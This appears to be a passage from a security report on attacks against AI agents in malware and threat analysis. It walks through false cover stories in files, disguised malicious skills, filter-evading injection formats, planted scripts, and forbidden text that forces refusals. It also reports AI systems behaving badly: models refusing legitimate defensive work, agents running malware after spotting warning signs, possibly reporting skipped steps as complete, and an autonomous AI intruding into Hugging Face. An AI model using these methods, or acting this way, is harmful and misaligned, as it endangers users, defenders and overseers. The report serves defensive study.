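### ALIBI: a cover story inside the file

*ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a cover story would work where such commands fail. The researchers took 50 malicious Windows programs from MalwareBazaar, a public malware collection, and extracted the metadata, imports and strings from each. From this material, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro classified each program as benign, unknown, suspicious or malicious. It classified 35 of the 50 unmodified programs as malicious. The researchers measured the attack only on those 35, since the other 15 had no malicious verdict to change.

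The researchers then added a small block of text to each program, in a part of the file that never runs. The text described the program as part of a real endpoint security product (software that watches a computer for signs of attack) and its suspicious abilities as normal functions of that product. The text contained no instructions for the model. The researchers adjusted details such as the version number and date to match, but didn't change the program's instructions or imports.

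Gemini classified 30 of the 35 programs as benign. With explicit override text instead, it classified none as benign. This difference is far too large to be chance, although with only 35 programs, the true success rate of the overrides could be as high as about 10%.

The cover story worked well because security software does many of the things that spyware does. It monitors other programs, may capture the screen, restarts with the computer, and reports to a remote server. Choi and colleagues compared three stories on the same 35 programs, without the forged dates and version numbers. Gemini called 14 programs benign when the text presented them as academic samples, 18 as tools for an authorised security test, and 29 as security software. The first two stories relied on the model trusting the author's intentions, whereas the third gave a reason for each suspicious function. Forging the remaining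 metadata raised the total only to 30, and a repeat of the full attack gave 29, so the explanation accounted for nearly all of the effect.

The researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and repeated the attack on 40 malicious Linux programs with a story adapted to Linux.

| Model | Windows: called benign | Windows: any verdict below malicious | Linux: called benign | Linux: any verdict below malicious |
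|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 | 16 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 25 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 35 | 15 of 35 | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never called a program benign, which is the most important result for a SOC that automatically closes benign cases. The counts of lower verdicts probably overstate the attack's effect on these two models, because the 35 programs were the ones Gemini had called malicious. GPT-5.5 Pro called nine programs suspicious both with and without the cover story. If all nine were among the 35, the cover story lowered at most 16 of its verdicts.

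A downgrade from malicious to suspicious can still help an attacker if analysts work through the malicious cases first. When the verdict stayed malicious, the cover story also lowered the models' stated confidence, by 0.074 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 0.019 for Claude Opus 4.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. These small reductions would matter mainly to a SOC that sorts its queue by confidence.

The Linux programs were mostly malware that takes over routers and other small devices. Choi and colleagues think the story worked less well there because security software has no obvious reason to behave like that. Their explanation is plausible, but the Linux percentages are out of all 40 programs, including any that the model missed before the attack, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

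The same modifications made Windows Defender, Microsoft's conventional antivirus program, miss 10 of the 39 Windows programs it had detected before. Defender doesn't interpret the story, and the researchers attribute the misses to changes in the files' structure.

### How much a sceptical prompt helps

Choi and colleagues next told Gemini that whoever wrote a file controls its strings and metadata, and that any claim the file contains about itself needs verification. The prompt did not mention cover stories. Benign verdicts fell from 29 of the 35 programs (82.9%) to 15 (42.9%). No program did better against the sceptical prompt than against the original, so the improvement is real, but an agent that misses 15 of 35 known malicious programs is still not fit to clear files by itself. With a sample this small, the true miss rate could be from about 26% to 61%.

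Gemini's prompt instructed it to verify claims but gave it little evidence to check them against. The extracted material contained no decompiled code and no result from a signature check. Gemini could compare the file's explanations with its imports, but a well-written false explanation would match them too. Claude Opus 4.7 did better partly because it treated the explanations as suspicious. It reasoned that genuine products rarely contain comments defending their behaviour to people who take them apart.

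All the programs in the experiment were malicious, so a model that called every file malicious would have scored perfectly, and the results don't show how often the sceptical prompt would lead Gemini to call genuine security software malicious. The attack may also be stronger than it appears here, because the researchers fixed the text in advance and gave the attacker one attempt per program. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was already in use in mid-2025, and newer models may be harder to fool.

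### Why resisting instructions is a different skill

An agent can reject a command planted in a file it is inspecting without knowing anything about malware, because the file shouldn't contain instructions about what to report. Legitimate programs, however, contain a manufacturer's name and a description of the product's functions, and the agent needs both to tell a remote-support tool from spyware. To reject a false description, it needs evidence from another source.

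Training a model to ignore misplaced commands gives it little practice at checking facts. Pasquini and colleagues found the same weakness in IT repair agents, which rejected ordinary injections but accepted false diagnoses.

Lin and Yu (2026), in *PhantomSkill*, tested malicious skills, which are packages that agents install to extend their own abilities. Skills contain written instructions and often scripts for the agent to run. On GPT-5.5, malicious commands in the written instructions never succeeded. Openly malicious scripts succeeded in 46.3% of trials, and malicious scripts rewritten to look like ordinary programming mistakes succeeded in 58.8%. The disguise also made the agent less likely to warn the user or ask for confirmation, which it did in 11.4% of trials instead of 25.4%.

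An automated reviewer running on GPT-4o labelled all the openly malicious scripts as malware but only 76.3% of the disguised ones. It reported a security weakness in 98.9% of the disguised scripts, so it usually detected the dangerous code but sometimes underestimated the intent behind it. A company that blocks malware but leaves security weaknesses to be fixed later would have installed some of the disguised scripts.

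Claude Opus 4.7 did much better in this experiment as well. It detected 90% of the disguised scripts, and only 3.3% of the attacks succeeded. Resistance to false context evidently varies between models and can improve.

Filtering out suspicious text before the model reads it can also fail if an attacker changes the text's formatting. *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks* (Crawford and McClure, 2026) studied 20 programs containing text that imitated a decompiler's output for a different, harmless program. A simple filter could catch the original attacks by looking for the punctuation in their fake message markers. Changing the style of the brackets made the filter miss all 20. Of these altered attacks, 8 still fooled the small model they were designed for, and 10 fooled a larger one.

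A trained classifier was harder to beat, and an automated search failed to find wording that would get past it in the list of strings. But a file's author can store text so that it appears in the decompiler's output but not in the list of strings, so a filter must check everything the model will read, whichever tool produced it.

### Friendly Fire: when inspection runs the attacker's program

In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, showed that false context could also lead an agent to run malware. Its demonstration, Friendly Fire, began with a copy of geopy, a widely used Python library for looking up map coordinates. The researchers added a malicious program, a script that started it, and a note in the documentation recommending the script as a routine security check. They also added harmless source code that appeared to belong to the malicious program.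 The library itself used none of these files.

The researchers then asked two coding agents to test the security of the library. Anthropic's Claude Code ran with three models (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8), and OpenAI's Codex ran with GPT-5.5. Both agents read the documentation, inspected the added files, decided that the script would help with the review, and ran it. This started the attacker's program on the researchers' machine.

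Neither agent asked the user first. Claude Code was in "auto mode" and Codex in "auto-review", in which a second AI system approves commands it judges safe and stops those that look risky. Both modes are meant as a compromise between asking the user about every command and asking about none. The Hacker News notes that users had to switch these modes on at the time. The program ran directly on the host because the tested setup had no sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach).

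AI Now calls the attack a prompt injection because the documentation contained an instruction. But the instruction was like the advice that real projects give their contributors, and it matched what the user had asked for. The attack could succeed without the agent disobeying anyone, as long as the agent believed that the script was a security tool. The decoy source code supported that belief. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained any prompt injections, both said they saw none.

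In some runs the agents found evidence against the story and ran the program anyway. Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files were not part of the official geopy library, and Opus 4.8 noticed that the program didn't match its supposed source code. Either discovery should have stopped the inspection. Better detection alone would not have prevented these failures, because nothing in the agents' setup barred them from running a file after they found a mismatch.

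AI Now reports that the attack worked "numerous times" but gives no success rate. The researchers wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6 and it worked on the other three models without changes, so the problem was not specific to one model. The Hacker News found no reports of criminals using it. AI Now concludes that agents able to run commands should not read untrusted code at all, which is a broader claim than this experiment can establish.

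### What the vendors have changed since

The AI Now Institute told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack, although it fell outside both companies' rules for reporting security flaws. Neither company had replied to a request for comment when ITPro published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*.

In August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes several protections, including a check of files and other outside content for attempts to hijack the agent. If the check finds something, it adds a warning to the model's input. The announcement is not a reply to Friendly Fire and reports no results for it.

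Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's auto-review mode. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of auto-review after the test.

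Evidence that people are bad at spotting dangerous commands also supports automatic approval. In another of Anthropic's studies, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their normal approval requests. Only 13.6% refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Asking a person to approve every step would therefore be a poor remedy for Friendly Fire, particularly when the dangerous command looks like a routine security check.

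The remaining 11% is still a lot for an agent whose job is to handle malware. The software developer Willison (2026) also doubted that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious package whose documentation includes instructions for the user to fetch and run a second package before testing. Friendly Fire works in much the same way.

Later in August the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that led Claude Code with Opus 5 to run malicious code about 80% of the time in auto mode. The model misjudged what an ordinary-looking command would do in the folder where it was working. It never followed a malicious instruction, so, as Willison later acknowledged, this wasn't a classic prompt injection. In a few runs Claude noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. The 720 failed injections also targeted Opus 5 in auto mode, so the model can be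 very good at ignoring planted commands and still run an attacker's program because it misunderstands its surroundings.

### A safer order of work

These experiments support a fixed workflow in which the model never has to judge a file's safety from the file alone.

1. Conventional software checks the signature, compares the file with known good and known bad copies, and extracts the code, imports and strings. It records where each item came from.
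2. The model reads the results, with everything the author could have written marked as a claim, and suggests what the program may do.
3. The model requests further checks from a short list of tools. A separate program decides whether to allow each request.
4. If someone needs to run the file, it runs on a disposable machine that holds no passwords and has no access to the organisation's network.
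5. A fixed rule turns the evidence into a verdict, and "benign" requires support from outside the file.

An ALIBI program would probably fail at the first step because its strings would name a well-known security company whose signature the attacker couldn't produce. The software could then report this mismatch to the model. Choi and colleagues recommend checks of this kind but didn't build or test them.

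For Friendly Fire, comparing the copy of geopy with the official release would have revealed the added files before any model read the documentation. The agent should then have been unable to run those files on the user's machine, however useful they looked. The comparison would miss malicious files that an attacker had inserted into the official release, so the ban on running code matters even when the comparison finds no added files.

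Santos-Grueiro tested the third step on 20 small, harmless programs, using GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 as analysts. When planted text in a program called for an unsafe action, the models proposed that action in 35 of 40 cases. Marking the text as data reduced the number to 15. A separate program then checked each proposal against the permissions the human analyst had given. It refused all 15 and allowed all 40 matching requests from the analyst. In a later test with real analysis tools, the models made no unsafe proposals in 32 sessions. The danger therefore depends heavily on the setup, but the permission check doesn't rely on the model resisting the planted text.

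The record of where each item came from also prevents double counting. If a program contains a planted string, a string extractor, a decompiler and a third analysis tool may all report it. Their reports should count as one piece of evidence because they all repeat text that one person wrote. Santos-Grueiro used such strings to make harmless programs appear to have malicious abilities. An attacker might do the same to discredit a rival's software or waste an analyst's time.

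A rule that required enough supporting evidence never accepted the false claim when the models worked from one tool at a time, but it accepted the claim in all 32 cases when they received the output of all three tools together. Grouping the reports by origin reduced false acceptances to zero, and the rule still accepted all 32 true claims in a separate control. More tools can therefore make an agent's conclusions worse if the harness doesn't record that the tools are reading the same bytes.

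The final report needs the same check. In all 32 cases the model repeated the false claim in its free-text answer, where the rule could not reject it. Santos-Grueiro solved this by having a program write the report only from claims that passed the check. The analyst loses some of the model's commentary, but without this step a claim that failed the check can still reach the person who makes the decision.

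The rule for benign verdicts would leave some harmless files uncleared, a drawback that none of these experiments measured. Plenty of legitimate software has no signature, especially small open-source tools and in-house scripts. Suppose a team receives 1,000 unfamiliar files a day, 20 of them malicious, and outside evidence clears 700 of the harmless ones. The other 300 can't receive a benign verdict, though only 20 of them are malicious. Running those files on disposable machines would expose some of the 20, and the team could reduce the 300 by registering its own scripts in advance. People would still have to examine many harmless files, because a quiet test run doesn't clear a program that may have recognised the test.

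## When safety filters stop the defender

An agent that inspects files or logs may reach no verdict because its model refuses the task. AI developers try to stop people from using their models to write malware or break into systems, but a request to analyse a real attack looks much like a request for help with one. An incident responder who asks what an intruder's commands do sends the model the same commands as someone who wants to copy the attack. An attacker can also trigger a refusal by adding text on a forbidden subject to a file the agent will read.

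### How often models refuse legitimate defenders

Developers train models to decline some requests. Many also run classifiers, separate AI systems that check a model's inputs and outputs and block anything that looks dangerous. A provider can switch off a classifier for a trusted customer, but the model keeps its trained tendency to refuse.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals in 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend working computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the three models tested, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of them overall, with rates of 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Meta's Llama 3.3. The study counted vague answers that left out the useful details as refusals.

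The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (closing off weaknesses before an attacker uses them), 34.3% of those about malware analysis, 18.9% of those about incident response and none about log analysis. They refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. But attack terms and claims of authority predicted individual refusals only slightly better than chance, while a statistical representation of the whole request's meaning predicted them well. This suggests the models weren't simply matching a list of banned words, so replacing a few words may not be enough to avoid a refusal.

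Models seemed more likely to refuse a request when told that the work was authorised. They refused 21.8% of requests that included this claim and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed the claim from the same tasks, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, so the claim itself was probably part of the cause. Attackers make the same claim, and the models may have learned to treat it as a sign of an attack. The paper also reports a 50% refusal rate for requests with both an attack term and a claim of authorisation, but the other rates imply that this figure rests on only about ten requests.

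A person can reword a refused request. Campbell and colleagues, who didn't test agents, warn that an agent may instead skip the step and report the task complete. If each step had an independent 12.2% chance of refusal, 48% of five-step investigations would include at least one refusal.

### Hades: forbidden text inside malware

Hades was a wave of malware that spread in June 2026 through PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* lists 23 malicious package versions, found just after a batch of 37 malicious files. Some were altered versions of real bioinformatics tools, and others imitated popular packages under misspelled names. The malware stole passwords, cloud keys and other credentials from developers' computers and the systems that build their software.

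The main malicious file began with a long comment, which is text the computer skips when it runs a program. SC Media reports that the comment contained fake system instructions and text about producing biological and nuclear weapons. If a scanner gave the file to a language model from the top, the model would read the comment before the malicious code. The attacker didn't need the model to obey the fake instructions, because a refusal would also end the analysis.

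Security companies disagree about the comment's purpose. StepSecurity, which protects software build systems, describes it as an instruction to ignore the code and call the package clean. Socket emphasises the refusals, as does a public database record, OSV's *Malicious code in pyphetools (PyPI)*. Both may be right, since a model that obeys the comment could call the package clean, while a cautious model could refuse to analyse it. Other malware has been designed to make AI analysts refuse, including the Mac backdoor that SentinelLABS examined.

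Socket found that several conventional methods still worked against Hades:

- YARA rules, which search files for patterns typical of known malware
- entropy checks, which find unusually random data that may be encrypted or disguised code
- parsing, which analyses the program's structure
- string extraction, together with deobfuscation, which undoes the disguise
- behavioural rules, which look for suspicious actions

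None of these methods has a safety filter that the comment could set off.

No one appears to have measured how often Hades made AI scanners fail. Socket, StepSecurity and Zscaler analysed the malware but gave no failure rate. The only test on record, reported in Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, is a single chat in which a user gave the file to Anthropic's Fable and the service paused the conversation. Tom's Hardware calls this "by no means scientific" and expects dedicated scanners to do better. Socket shows its AI scanner catching one of the packages, but that package didn't contain the file with the comment, so the example doesn't show whether the scanner can resist it.

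### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, real attack evidence caused the same problem without anyone planting forbidden text. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that an autonomous AI system had broken into its internal network, taken credentials and moved between several groups of servers over a weekend. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) reports that the attacker was a set of OpenAI models under evaluation.

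AI helped detect the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a system in which language models triage security records to separate real signals from daily noise, and credits the combination of several signals with exposing the attack. But noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which covers the company's later timeline, reports that the system didn't raise the alerts' priority as it should have, and that nobody connected the alerts while the attack was running. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

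The attacker left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face ran AI agents over all of it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials involved, extract signs of the intrusion that could be searched for elsewhere, and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days.

It first tried to run the analysis on frontier models through commercial services, but this meant sending them large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The disclosure doesn't name the models, but noze reports that the later timeline identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Anthropic lists log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering among the uses that Fable 5's classifiers are not meant to block, so by that standard Fable's refusals were false alarms. The 2024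 models had refused no log analysis in the student competition, which suggests that a low refusal rate on everyday questions doesn't reliably predict how a model will respond to raw evidence of a serious attack.

Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Hugging Face used a quantised version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Running the model internally also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

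Even with the AI analysis, responders couldn't tell real rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence) from test code the intruding agents had scattered around the network, according to a post for the training organisation SANS by Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident. The company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Hugging Face hasn't published a check of GLM 5.2's accuracy or a comparison with the models that refused.

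### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Forbidden text planted in a file | Real attack evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat a refusal as an alert | Stops the file from passing unexamined | Shows that the analysis is incomplete, but doesn't complete it | More cases for other tools and people |
| Remove irrelevant text first | Works on comments, less well on text elsewhere | Little help, because the alarming text is the evidence | Possible loss of evidence |
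| Keep an open-weight model ready | May help, but untested on Hades | Worked for Hugging Face | Hardware, staff and testing in advance |
| Get verified access | Uncertain, because it relaxes filters on hacking, not on weapons | Should reduce refusals | Vetting, and often data retention by the provider |

Every defensive agent should treat a refusal as an alert, because this takes little effort and prevents the worst outcome. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* recommends that a scanner escalate any file it refuses to analyse and never clear it. The harness can do this reliably by requiring a verdict in a fixed format and counting anything else, such as a blocked request, a timeout or general advice, as "not analysed".

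A refusal can also be useful evidence that a package is malicious. Suppose a scanner reads 10,000 packages a day, 20 of them malicious, and forbidden text makes it refuse 10 of those 20. If it also refuses 0.5% of the harmless packages, it refuses about 60 a day. One in six of these is malicious, compared with one in 500 of all packages, so they deserve attention first. An attacker could then fill the review queue by publishing many harmless packages with forbidden text, so it makes sense to run the conventional checks on refused files before a person sees them.

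Removing comments before analysis would have kept the Hades text from the model without changing what the program does. But an attacker could instead put the text in variable names or in code that never runs, as Clive Robinson points out in a comment on Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026). The software that removes the text should also keep the original file and tell the model that it removed such text, since legitimate packages have little reason to contain instructions about weapons.

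Hugging Face recommends that organisations have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident. Lee agrees, and argues that a process for requesting an exception from a provider is no substitute. The advice is sound for organisations that can afford the hardware. However, a model that refuses less is not necessarily harder to deceive, so it still needs limits on its tools.

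### Access programmes in December 2026

OpenAI already gave vetted users of GPT-5.5 fewer classifier refusals, so the security executive Diana Kelley overstated the problem when she told SecureWorld after the intrusion that no frontier provider offered legitimate responders a verified way around the filters. But OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme only after the intrusion, by which time Hugging Face had analysed its logs with GLM 5.2.

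OpenAI and Anthropic have since expanded their programmes. In August, OpenAI announced two levels in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has offered three since October.

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response, finding and fixing flaws | Individuals and organisations |
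| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Advanced research into flaws, testing whether attacks work | Individuals and organisations |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis | Individuals and organisations |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test them | Organisations |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, after a review involving the US government |

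Daybreak Blue removes OpenAI's classifiers but leaves the model's own refusals in place. In an internal OpenAI test of advanced requests, such as chaining several flaws into one attack, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with the classifiers and 2.0% without them, so removing them made almost no difference. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and available through Daybreak Red, completed 95%. But most defenders don't need a model to build attacks, and OpenAI gave no equivalent figures for malware analysis or incident response, so the test doesn't show how well Daybreak Blue would have worked for Hugging Face.

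Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days, which is slow for a team in the middle of an intrusion, though everyday triage doesn't require approval. The access covers models including recent versions of Mythos, Opus and Sonnet, but not Fable. Approved users may still meet some refusals. To check for misuse, Anthropic normally keeps the data members submit, although some organisations are exempt. A company that doesn't want stolen credentials stored elsewhere may prefer its own model. Security firms need separate approval to use this access for their customers.

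With verified access, the provider checks the person or company behind the account, so the model doesn't have to judge a claim of authority that anyone could have written in the prompt. A stolen account would give an attacker the same privileges, so both companies have tightened their login rules. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September. From 15 December, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login methods for Defense Access and will no longer allow long-lived access keys.

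### Should the filters be this broad?

Anthropic argues for a "safety margin", which means blocking some harmless requests to catch more of the dangerous ones. It made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It reasons that a refused defender loses time, but a successful attacker with a very capable model could seriously damage many organisations. Weak filters can also lead to defenders losing access altogether. In June the US government blocked distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's cyber safeguards, according to Fortune (2026).

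Providers also have good reason to distrust what users say about themselves. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers found they could get past GLM 5.2's limits just by saying they wanted to protect their company. A provider that hosts a model can detect and ban such users, but nobody can do this once an attacker has downloaded the model.

Critics reply that attackers already have those downloadable models, so strict filters mostly burden people who follow the rules. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, used the Hugging Face case to argue against restricting American models on tasks that Chinese models will do anyway. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that filters are "speed bumps rather than barricades" against attackers with time and money.

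The critics' argument is much stronger for analyzing attacks than for building them. An attacker who wrote a set of commands gains little from a model's explanation of them, while the responder may urgently need it. But the strongest hosted models can do things that weaker ones can't in finding new flaws and turning them into attacks, as AISI's tests on Zero Energy showed. Keeping that ability from attackers for even a few months gives defenders time to fix the flaws such a model can find.

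Developers publish more about how well their safeguards stop attackers than about how often they block defenders. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to bypass its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI expected the new safeguards to cause more friction for defenders than it ultimately wants, but did not report how often they refuse legitimate requests. Without that rate, a SOC has to test a model on evidence from its own past incidents to find out whether the model will do the work.

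Another option is to give defenders a powerful model's output without letting them prompt it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the model in the background and return only a specific output, such as an alert or a suggested fix. An attacker who buys such a product has little room to misuse the model. This approach suits routine work better than unusual intrusions, where responders need to ask questions that the product's designers didn't foresee.

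## Collecting threat intelligence from sources that may lie

Threat intelligence is information about attackers and their methods that helps an organisation decide what to look for, fix or block. Much of it consists of indicators, which are addresses, file hashes (short codes calculated from files' contents) or behaviours linked to an attack. If another company reports that an intruder controlled its servers from a certain address, an agent can search its own organisation's logs for that address and block it. The agent usually can't inspect the other company's servers, so it has to decide whether to believe the report.

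Sources of threat intelligence include official advisories, vulnerability reports and material from criminal forums, according to the survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026). Industry now applies language models to threat intelligence mainly through agents that investigate in several steps, according to *CTIFoundry* (2026), and an attacker can interfere at every step.

| Step | What the agent does | Matching attack |
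|---|---|---|
| Collect | Reads reports, forums and code sites | Publish an invented report |
| Extract | Pulls out indicators and techniques | Mix false or unrelated details into a report |
| Check | Compares sources, considers who is responsible | Copy one claim to many sites, imitate another group |
| Store | Saves the results for later searches | Poison the agent's memory or document store |
| Act | Publishes a warning or blocks an address | Get a legitimate service blocked |

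Models make mistakes in collecting threat intelligence even when nobody is trying to deceive them. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) tested GPT-4-class models on a real team's workflow of sorting 488 articles by relevance, following up 55 web addresses and drafting reports. According to a survey, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), the models sorted articles adequately but got worse at each later stage, and none met the analysts' standard for working out who was behind a complex attack. Newer models may do better. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) gives one cause of these mistakes. A report on one attack often mentions other groups that used the same methods, and a model may attach those details to the wrong attack.

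### Invented reports

In late January 2026, a supposed ransomware group called 0APT opened a leak site, where such groups name victims to pressure them to pay, and listed more than 200 organisations in about a week. GuidePoint Security concluded that a listing was almost certainly fabricated if the company had found no ransom note or encrypted files and had not heard from the group. Intel 471 (2026) says some of the real companies on the list had reportedly started incident response by then. A rival group later leaked 0APT's access logs and source code, which Halcyon says confirmed that every victim claim was fabricated.

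An agent that watched leak sites and opened an incident for each named customer or supplier would have wasted a lot of work on 0APT. But ignoring such a group for good would also be a mistake. CyberScoop notes that two earlier groups, Babuk2 and FunkSec, began with unproven victim lists and later had confirmed victims. The agent should record each listing as a claim and look for evidence inside the named organisation before treating it as an intrusion.

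Longer fake reports also take little effort to write. Ranade and colleagues were already generating them with a language model in 2021. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) summarises a later study by Huang and colleagues, which found that people could not tell generated threat intelligence from the real thing, whatever their background. An agent therefore shouldn't rely on professional style or technical detail as evidence that a report is true.

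### Extracting claims from a doctored report

A genuine report can also mislead an agent if someone alters it before the agent reads it. *ARBITRA* (Jin and Shin, 2026) studied agents that read a report and list the attack techniques it describes, using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques and the groups known to use them. The researchers altered reports by adding conflicting statements about techniques, mixing in passages from unrelated reports, or rewording descriptions to make the real techniques harder to recognise. These problems also occur by accident. Analysts used at least four names for the group behind the SolarWinds intrusion before they agreed that the names meant the same attackers, so an agent could easily have mistaken one campaign for several.

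Jin and Shin's system has several models read the whole report and propose techniques. It accepts any technique that every model proposes. For each of the others, the models use the report to argue for and against it. Each argument gets a score from 0 to 1, and a fixed formula raises the technique's score for strong support and lowers it for strong objections. When the researchers altered the reports, the system's precision (the share of its listed techniques that were correct) fell about half as much as that of frontier models working alone.

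This improvement is useful, but it can only establish what the report supports. A completely invented report that describes a technique clearly and consistently should pass, and it would skip the argument stage if every model accepted it. Checking whether the report is true requires evidence from outside it.

### When three reports are really one

Suppose an agent finds an unfamiliar address in its logs. Before the agent reads any reports, the address has a 10% chance of being malicious, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a report calling an address malicious is four times as likely to appear if the address is malicious as if it is harmless. Each such independent report then multiplies the odds by 4.

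| Evidence | Odds | Probability that the address is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One report, or three copies of one report | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Two independent reports | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| Three independent reports | 64 to 9 | 88% |

Reports are independent when the people who wrote them observed the attack separately, for example on the networks of different customers. Three blogs that repeat one company's post add no evidence beyond that post, so an agent that counted each blog separately would believe the claim was 88% likely instead of the correct 31%. To avoid this, the agent must trace each report to the original observation. A copied typo or an identical list of addresses in the same order is a good sign that two reports share a source.

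The starting odds matter just as much. The odds that a widely used payment service's address is malicious may start at only 1 to 999, and three independent reports would raise the probability to only 6%. An agent that starts every address at 10% would block the payment service far too readily. The multiplier also depends on the source. On a site where anyone can post, an attacker can accuse a harmless address as easily as a guilty one, so the multiplier for a post there may need to be close to 1.

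AuthRank is an attempt to automate some of this judgement. It adapts PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. A language model compares pairs of documents, and if a newer document appears to continue the discussion in an older one, the older one gains authority. A document's score also depends on its authors' earlier work and gradually falls as the document ages. The agent first retrieves documents that match its question, then prefers those with more authority.

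Jia and colleagues built a collection of about 300 excerpts and added ten false passages for each of five questions about known hacking groups. One set described Cozy Bear, a Russian group, as Chinese. With AuthRank, the model answered four questions correctly. It declined to answer the fifth, for which it had retrieved only false passages.

They also tested a lie that an attacker publishes before the attack. In an invented blog post, the attacker called a new web address harmless, noted that no antivirus product had flagged it, and advised readers to suppress alerts about it. The attacker planned to use the address for malware. Without AuthRank, the model classified the address as benign based on that one post. With AuthRank, it answered "unknown", which was correct because a clean record is very little evidence that an address is safe when nobody has used it yet.

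Five questions and one blog post are too few to give a reliable success rate. AuthRank also gives low scores to new findings by unknown authors, which may include the first warning of a real attack. The researchers didn't measure how often this happens or test an attacker who tries to build up authority. As with the three copies, such an attacker could publish a series of posts that build on each other, because a document gains authority when later ones agree with it.

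### False clues about who is responsible

Attackers can also plant clues that point to someone else. The Olympic Destroyer malware of 2018 is the standard example. Jin and Shin describe how its makers, whom investigators identified as the Russian group Sandworm, designed it to look like the work of North Korea's Lazarus Group.

AI agents may make such imitation easier. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the public ATT&CK profiles of five state-backed groups and told it to attack as each of them. The agents attacked two simulated networks, each with an AI defender, in 20 experiments. They broke into the business network in all ten attempts. On that network, between 55% (Lazarus) and 80% (the Russian group APT29) of the techniques they used were in the profile of the group they were imitating.

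The researchers conclude that anyone with a suitable model can now plausibly pass for one of these groups. This goes further than their evidence, since they didn't ask any analyst to name the attacker. Several groups also share many techniques, so a 55% match with Lazarus means little unless we know how well the same attack matched the other four. The agents' behaviour was fairly uniform. All five characters began with the same scanning and password guessing, and in eight of the ten attacks on the business network they took over the same monitoring tool. None used custom malware or encrypted control channels, which are often important evidence in real investigations.

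The experiment does give analysts good reason to put less weight on a list of techniques. If different attackers run similar agents, their attacks may look alike even when nobody is trying to frame anyone. Models are also not very good at noticing deliberate deception. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*. GPT-5 had the best score for detecting false clues about the attacker, at 0.68 out of 1. It scored 0.91 at rating the reliability of sources, though on a different measure.

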